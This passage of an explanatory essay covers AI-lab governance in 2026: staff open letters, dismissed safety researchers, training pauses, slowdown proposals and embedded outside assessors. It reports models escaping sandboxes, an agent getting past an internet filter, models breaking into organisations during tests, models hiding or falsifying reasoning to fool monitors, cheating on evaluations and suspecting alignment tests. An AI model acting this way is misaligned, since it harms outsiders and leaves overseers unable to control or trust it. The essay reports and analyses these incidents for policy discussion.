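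In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have lost many of the signers who made it matter. He also printed a reply from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Soares said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. John Schulman, a signer and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

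Schulman's suggestion was the closest to what Berg's group had done. The signers of 2026 had some reason to argue that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that doesn't explain why the companies could not begin work on methods for checking one another, which they could have done without any of them losing its lead.

### Whom the signers speak for

Support was uneven across the companies. About half the signatures from the three largest groups came from Anthropic, which employs about a fifth of those companies' combined staff. Andrew Trask compiled these figures from the list and from LinkedIn on the day of the launch, and thezvi reprinted them.

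| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The percentages understate support among researchers, because the totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and other staff who may not have been asked to sign. Mowshowitz noted that a much larger share of the best-known names had signed, and that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. The lack of a signature is hard to interpret, because some of the other 96% will have disagreed with the statement, while others may not have seen it or may have thought it too weak. The signers had no mandate from people outside the companies, who would bear most of the consequences.

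A survey of randomly chosen staff at the leading AI companies would be a better guide, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest large study is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Most people invited did not respond, and many respondents worked at universities. Still, the survey suggests that many people who develop AI worry about it, but do not necessarily favour slowing down.

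*It's about power* (2023), by David Widder and colleagues, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 more. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often couldn't get a concern resolved, because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs or because the organisation's incentives worked against it. Few of them worked on frontier AI, where researchers are richer and can find new jobs more easily, so money should be a weaker restraint there, though secrecy is probably a stronger one.

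### What objecting costs

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

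OpenAI denied this. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that there was more to the case than their letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company had looked for a leak after a September article described a design in its Astra model that made the model's reasoning less visible. It asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their private messages. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, called the reasons given to the three weak and inconsistent.

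Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, because the safety concern was closely related to the trade secret. A researcher can hardly explain to an outside expert why a model's reasoning is becoming harder to read without revealing something about its design. Boisjoly did not have this problem, since NASA already knew how the joint worked. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining staff have reason to be more careful about whom they talk to. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had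 shared only a harmless brainstorming document.

Reporting inside the company is safer, but it helps only if the person who receives the report is able and willing to act, as the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives found. This is why the signers of the 2024 letter also wanted a way to report to regulators and an independent body.

### The threat of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and that managers listen more to complaints from people who could leave. Loyalty keeps people in place long enough to complain. But those who care most about the problem are often the first to go, and then nobody is left to keep raising it.

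AI companies are unusually vulnerable to staff leaving because they compete for a small number of researchers. Wiblin thinks this explains why staff objections have achieved so much for so little effort, and OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements supports his view. Employees showed this leverage most clearly in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares was in doubt. Their threat had nothing to do with safety demands, and nobody has organised a comparable one in favour of restraint.

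Individual departures have had less effect. Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the largest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon also asked colleagues to rethink their work. No mass departure followed.

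Leaving can also make a race worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the result was another competitor.

People who object individually may believe that nobody else agrees, and a joint letter shows them that others do. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking for limits on military AI. They wrote that the government's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

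### Fears about unreleased models

By November, the argument inside the companies had shifted from future tools to existing models. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that the models were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

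OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Mills printed them, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out that the article names none of the employees. Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of some 16,000, and Mills gives no figure for "many". Several sources may have been describing the same few tests. But their account fits what was already public. An unreleased model led the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The claim that control is getting harder is therefore better supported than the claim about how many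 employees want to stop.

Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only narrower products based on them. That would keep the models away from malicious customers, but the July attack came from an internal test. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The proposal would also leave a few companies to decide in private how to use the most capable systems, which is a stronger form of the objection critics made to Asilomar. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

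### Why AI has had no Asilomar

Berg's group needed the cooperation of a few dozen laboratories at most, many of which shared one source of funds. There are fewer AI companies, but they are in more than one country and no one funder has authority over them all. A company that kept working during a pause could also gain far more than a laboratory could have in 1974. Genentech's two founders started it with $500 each, and the first product was years away. Anthropic is now listed on the Nasdaq, so its shareholders, including employees who own stock, would lose money in a pause.

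AI development should be easier to check than DNA research in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a data centre that an outsider can find from its power supply, while a biologist could join two pieces of DNA on an ordinary bench. But nobody outside the data centre can see whether its computers are training a stronger model or answering customers' questions, or how far a new method has improved the results. The biologists of 1974 wanted to publish their results, so they could rely on one another's papers. Because AI companies want to keep their results secret, they would have to let outsiders in to check.

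## Training pauses and withheld models in 2026

In 2026 AI companies stopped work separately and on their own terms, unlike the biologists who signed the 1974 letter, who all gave up the same experiments at the same time. The companies mostly stopped after a model had broken out of a test. The two clear exceptions were OpenAI, which shelved a model that had done badly in internal tests, and Anthropic, which postponed the start of training for a new one. Stopping before an incident requires executives to give up time and revenue because of something that may never happen, without the evidence of failure that an incident provides.

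| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | Why | When it could restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Early tests could not rule out a Critical rating | When the work met the requirements |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Escapes by its agents in July | After two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | 28 August |
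| Summer | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Its own models' breaches during tests | After several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | When OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests | Shelved, with no new date |
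| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | January, if safety work has progressed enough |

### OpenAI from July to September

OpenAI's first known pause of the summer was a small one in July, when it halted an internal deployment of a model that had escaped its sandbox. Shortly afterward, it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

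On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for TIME that the company was also moving resources to safety. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Four days after restarting that run, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing Astra two days later.

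OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not specify safeguards for Critical models, so outsiders had no published standard to check the restart against. OpenAI may well have fixed the faults it knew about in August, but it decided for itself when it had done enough, a few days before it planned to start selling the model.

The next pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to another company's chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

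OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned the September pause and its "real competitive cost" without saying when it ended or what had changed. There are signs that work had resumed by then. A graph OpenAI published on 22 November included GPT-6.2 and an unnamed internal model beyond it, although OpenAI could have trained both before the pause. The decision to resume testing on 7 July had shown that a restart matters as much as a stop, but OpenAI seems to have published no account of restarting work after its longest pause of the year.

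GPT-6.1 Astra reflects better on OpenAI. The company had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, and it kept that promise here even though it meant withholding a flagship product. But the decision came eight days after an escape, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act without a recent incident.

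### Anthropic's summer and its November delay

Anthropic's first interruption of the year was involuntary. Its model Claude Fable 5 was offline for at least a week in June. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, the Trump administration said the model could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. Fable would refuse to hack a server, but it would repair security flaws in code, and a user could work out from the repair how to exploit the original flaw. The newsletter called the condition impossible to meet, because a model that is good at writing secure code necessarily understands insecure code. Anthropic was updating Fable again later in the year.

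On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Staff discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had responded to its own breach in much the same way.

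On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that no incident had led to the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If Amodei is not satisfied with the safety work by January, the delay will continue.

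In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes the safety and security work the delay is meant to allow. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Before adopting major new training methods, it was also checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

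UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the time lost to the delay. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If that is right, a six-week delay now postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

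Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on its successors. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. It has more effect when new models arrive faster, since 14 days adds about 8% to a six-month cycle but nearly half to a one-month cycle. Staff can still use the previous model for research during the wait, so the rule slows the process but does not stop it.

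Two weeks is also much shorter than the delay Amodei wants the law to require. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposed legislation could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. A company that waited that long alone would fall much further behind than one whose rivals also had to wait, which may be why Anthropic chose the shorter period. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February, so the November delay depends on the judgement of its executives, who can also end it.

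### Why Amodei wants a slowdown and not a stop

Amodei had already argued for a slower pace on 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the essay's three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to bring in authoritarian governments as far as possible.

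In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) keeps this plan and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a general limit on pace. Regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its commercial release, so the law would cover the period before release, when most of the 2026 incidents happened.

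He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build the technology, and he compares the opposite view to rolling "grim cosmic dice" whose odds nobody can change.

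Amodei justifies Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls the Race to the Top. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. A company that delays a model may therefore lose some of the influence that is supposed to justify building it.

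### An invented example with two companies

A small example with invented numbers shows why each company hesitates to stop alone. Suppose A and B are equally advanced, and each must decide whether to pause for six weeks. If only one continues, it gains a commercial lead worth 4 points and the other loses 4. Each company that continues also risks an accident that would harm both, with an expected loss of 3 points for A and 3 for B.

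| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −7, B gets +1 |
| **A continues** | A gets +1, B gets −7 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (+1 against 0) or continues (−6 against −7). The same is true for B, so both continue and get −6, although both would prefer to pause together and get 0. This happens even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the risk. A company that continues gains 4 points of commercial advantage and adds 3 points of risk to itself, and it ignores the 3 points of risk it imposes on the other.

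Now suppose the two companies agree that each will pause as long as the other does. If neither can check, a company that secretly continues still gets +1, so the temptation is unchanged. But if inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a secret run before it produces a lead, the other company resumes when they catch one, and both fall to −6. The expected value of cheating is then (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−6), or 1 − 7*q*, which is below zero once *q* exceeds one in seven. In this example, inspectors who would catch 15% of violations would make honesty the better choice, even without fines or courts.

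Both companies have to enter the agreement at the same time, because pausing alone is still the worst outcome. Inspectors also have to detect violations early, because a company caught after it has gained a lead has already benefited from the violation. A third company outside the agreement can also undermine it by overtaking both. In its November essay, OpenAI complains of roughly the situation companies face without inspectors. The company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

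Anthropic nevertheless delayed alone. In the example, that makes sense if the company thinks the risk to itself is worth more than 4 points, or if the lead is worth less than 3. Amodei's argument about recruits and customers is, in effect, that caution makes up for part of the loss it causes. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors at least did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. One day's price is poor evidence, though, because the company had been listed for eleven days and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

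### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's proposals for an agreement rely on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, for example that a training run will not harm anybody outside the company. It then breaks this into smaller claims, such as that agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff would stop them in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and critics can challenge any of them.

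OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for developers to agree on standards for challenging safety cases before a model is first used, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Altman and Brockman went further in their essay of 30 November. They wanted developers to stop at each of a series of capability thresholds until they could make a convincing case that their safeguards were adequate.

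This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as NASA's written procedures did before Challenger. It might have helped with the run of 20 September. A safety case for that run would presumably have relied on the internet filter, and a red team told to disprove the case would have had good reason to look for a way past the filter. The critics need some independence, however, because a company in a hurry can write a persuasive safety case for itself.

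Finding evidence is harder, because a safety case for training has to describe a model that does not exist yet, so the developer argues from earlier or smaller ones. Pachocki also expects methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. A case that was sound at the start of a run would need rechecking as the model improved.

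### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He gave a successor to today's reasoning monitors as an example of a sufficient advance. He thinks AI could help find many fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that in September he had already argued for voluntary slowdowns until companies shared safety standards.

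A common limit needs a common measure, and he suggested perplexity, used with other measurements. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is

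L = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

and the perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining consists of reducing it.

OpenAI tested its models on part of its internal code that it had kept out of their training. The third column below is e^(−L), the typical probability a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

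| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later internal model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot predict |

The last row is an extrapolation, not a limit Pachocki proposed. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that he named no first limit or starting date. Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. That is a reason to pause training at intervals and examine the model, but it also makes it hard to decide where the first pause should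 be.

Perplexity does have advantages over the alternatives. Benchmarks go out of date quickly as models reach full marks, and a limit on computing power would miss improvements in efficiency. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that these improvements are a large part of what AI contributes to AI research. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing the scores, because competitors can now see more clearly how far ahead it is.

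One weakness is that the score depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, a bigger gap than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still be using different test material, because OpenAI can't hand its private code to rivals. Outsiders also can't verify scores on text they have never seen. A neutral body would probably have to hold a secret test set and run every company's models on it.

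Perplexity also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including most of its skill at reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted that advance. It would also encourage companies approaching the limit to put their effort into later training, which the score doesn't reflect. Pachocki lists this weakness, and it is why the other measurements in his proposal matter at least as much as perplexity.

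OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about enforcement. OpenAI's limits would come from an agreement between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the November essay does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. That leaves *q* at zero in the two-company example. Amodei wants a law, with public agencies or licensed testers checking compliance.

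### Objections to slowing down

Many critics suspect the companies' motives. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that four leading US developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI) had endorsed a potential pause just as Anthropic was about to file for a huge stock market listing. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leaders could preserve their lead. OpenAI had another reason to welcome a pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that when Altman told staff in September about a possible joint pause, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200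 subscription.

The charge is stronger for some limits than for others. If every company must slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. A ceiling on capability, like Pachocki's, stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so it would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic more than their rivals. Expensive licensing could still keep out new companies. A selfish motive for proposing limits would not reduce the danger.

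The objection about less careful rivals is harder to answer, and Amodei partly accepts it. He says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the American lead, which is tolerable once but not several times a year. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with its government, but tighter controls may make China less willing to agree.

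Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supports his view that a company can hold back a model without an agreement. However, Meta delayed a launch, and most of the year's break-ins happened in tests before launch. A company that relies on its own judgement must also be able to bear the consequences when a rival judges differently.

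President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress followed his lead. But his administration had set the condition for Fable 5's return in June, so it was willing to keep a particular model off the market. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass a bill that he opposes.

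Others think a slowdown is too little. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that risk reports and mandatory tests would restrain a company that wanted to comply only on paper. He also thinks Amodei's argument about China applies to an American pause that China ignores, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't explain what evidence would convince him that it can't be.

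## Outside assessors at OpenAI

The limits that Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei proposed would need outsiders to check that companies kept to them. OpenAI had let outsiders test its models for years, mostly on terms it set. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations to provide embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to internal models, data and staff. One of the four, METR, had already examined OpenAI's work in June and August under quite different conditions.

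### Five questions about independence

Even an honest, skilled assessor can be easy for a company to manage. A company that chooses its assessors can pick a gentler one next time, and an assessor who depends on fees has a reason to keep the client happy. Whoever sets the scope can steer the work away from embarrassing decisions. Access determines which claims assessors can check and which they have to take on trust. Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns what the assessors found.

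| Question | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Hugging Face investigation, August | Agreements of 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | OpenAI, by giving METR access | OpenAI, by inviting METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | METR took no payment | METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits | METR takes no payment; OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
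| Who set the scope? | METR chose its tests, within the access it had | OpenAI set the dates, and its own response was out of scope | OpenAI and each assessor agreed it |
| What could the assessor see? | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | More than a thousand unredacted transcripts and the agents' message board | Selected models, training records and some staff |
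| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI had to approve the text | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public | OpenAI may redact confidential information, under rules that vary by assessor |

Payment matters less here than in most auditing. METR accepts access and computing resources from AI companies but no compensation, according to its *Featured Research*. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR still needs the companies' permission to come back.

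### Testing from outside in June

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a confidentiality agreement. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

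METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it was based partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company METR was assessing.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. Both sides understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also wrote that testing a finished model from outside can't establish whether the model has learned to evade the company's monitors, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

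A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had recommended that outside evaluators state which claim and which version of the system they tested, how much computing they used, and how they looked for cheating and other distortions. This is useful advice. When people reviewed METR's results for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, and discounted the successes it had obtained by cheating, the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6. But the recommendations cover the quality of the test, not who chose the evaluator or what the company removed from the report. In September OpenAI added that assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest.

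### Six days on site in August

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took place on OpenAI's premises. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days at the end of July. They wrote a report with questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts and another two days on site in mid-August.

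The extra visits improved the work. The investigators learned only on the third visit that a word they had thought referred to a stage of the agents' project was the name of one of the agents. But they could not have insisted on that visit, so the accuracy of the final report depended partly on OpenAI's goodwill.

They also had far more material than they could read. Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of them extremely long. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, presumably running on OpenAI's own models, since the company supplied the credits. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The main findings, such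 as the number of agents on the message board, are less vulnerable to such errors than the estimates of what those agents were trying to do.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but METR had secured the right to describe the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This lets readers know whether they are missing something important without revealing what it is. METR had included the same kind of statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases.

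After comments from OpenAI, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR said it had been aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. This had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Few auditors make such an admission, which suggests that an assessor can come under pressure even if it is unpaid, because the next investigation also depends on an invitation.

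The scope had a greater effect on what the public learned, because it left out OpenAI's response. The agreed dates began on 26 June, the day before on-call staff advised letting the test continue, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

In a separate exercise on tighter terms, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI staff accompanied them and that they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified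 this.

### The November agreements

The four assessors OpenAI named in November have separate tasks and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and versions saved during training, relevant data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality but not for unfavourable findings |
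| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, test results, safety case documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
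| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training and help correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's role is described in the most detail, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Safety cases are built from smaller claims like these, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases.

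Reading a model's reasoning can change what assessors conclude from such a test. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. None of the comparison samples contained signs this strong.

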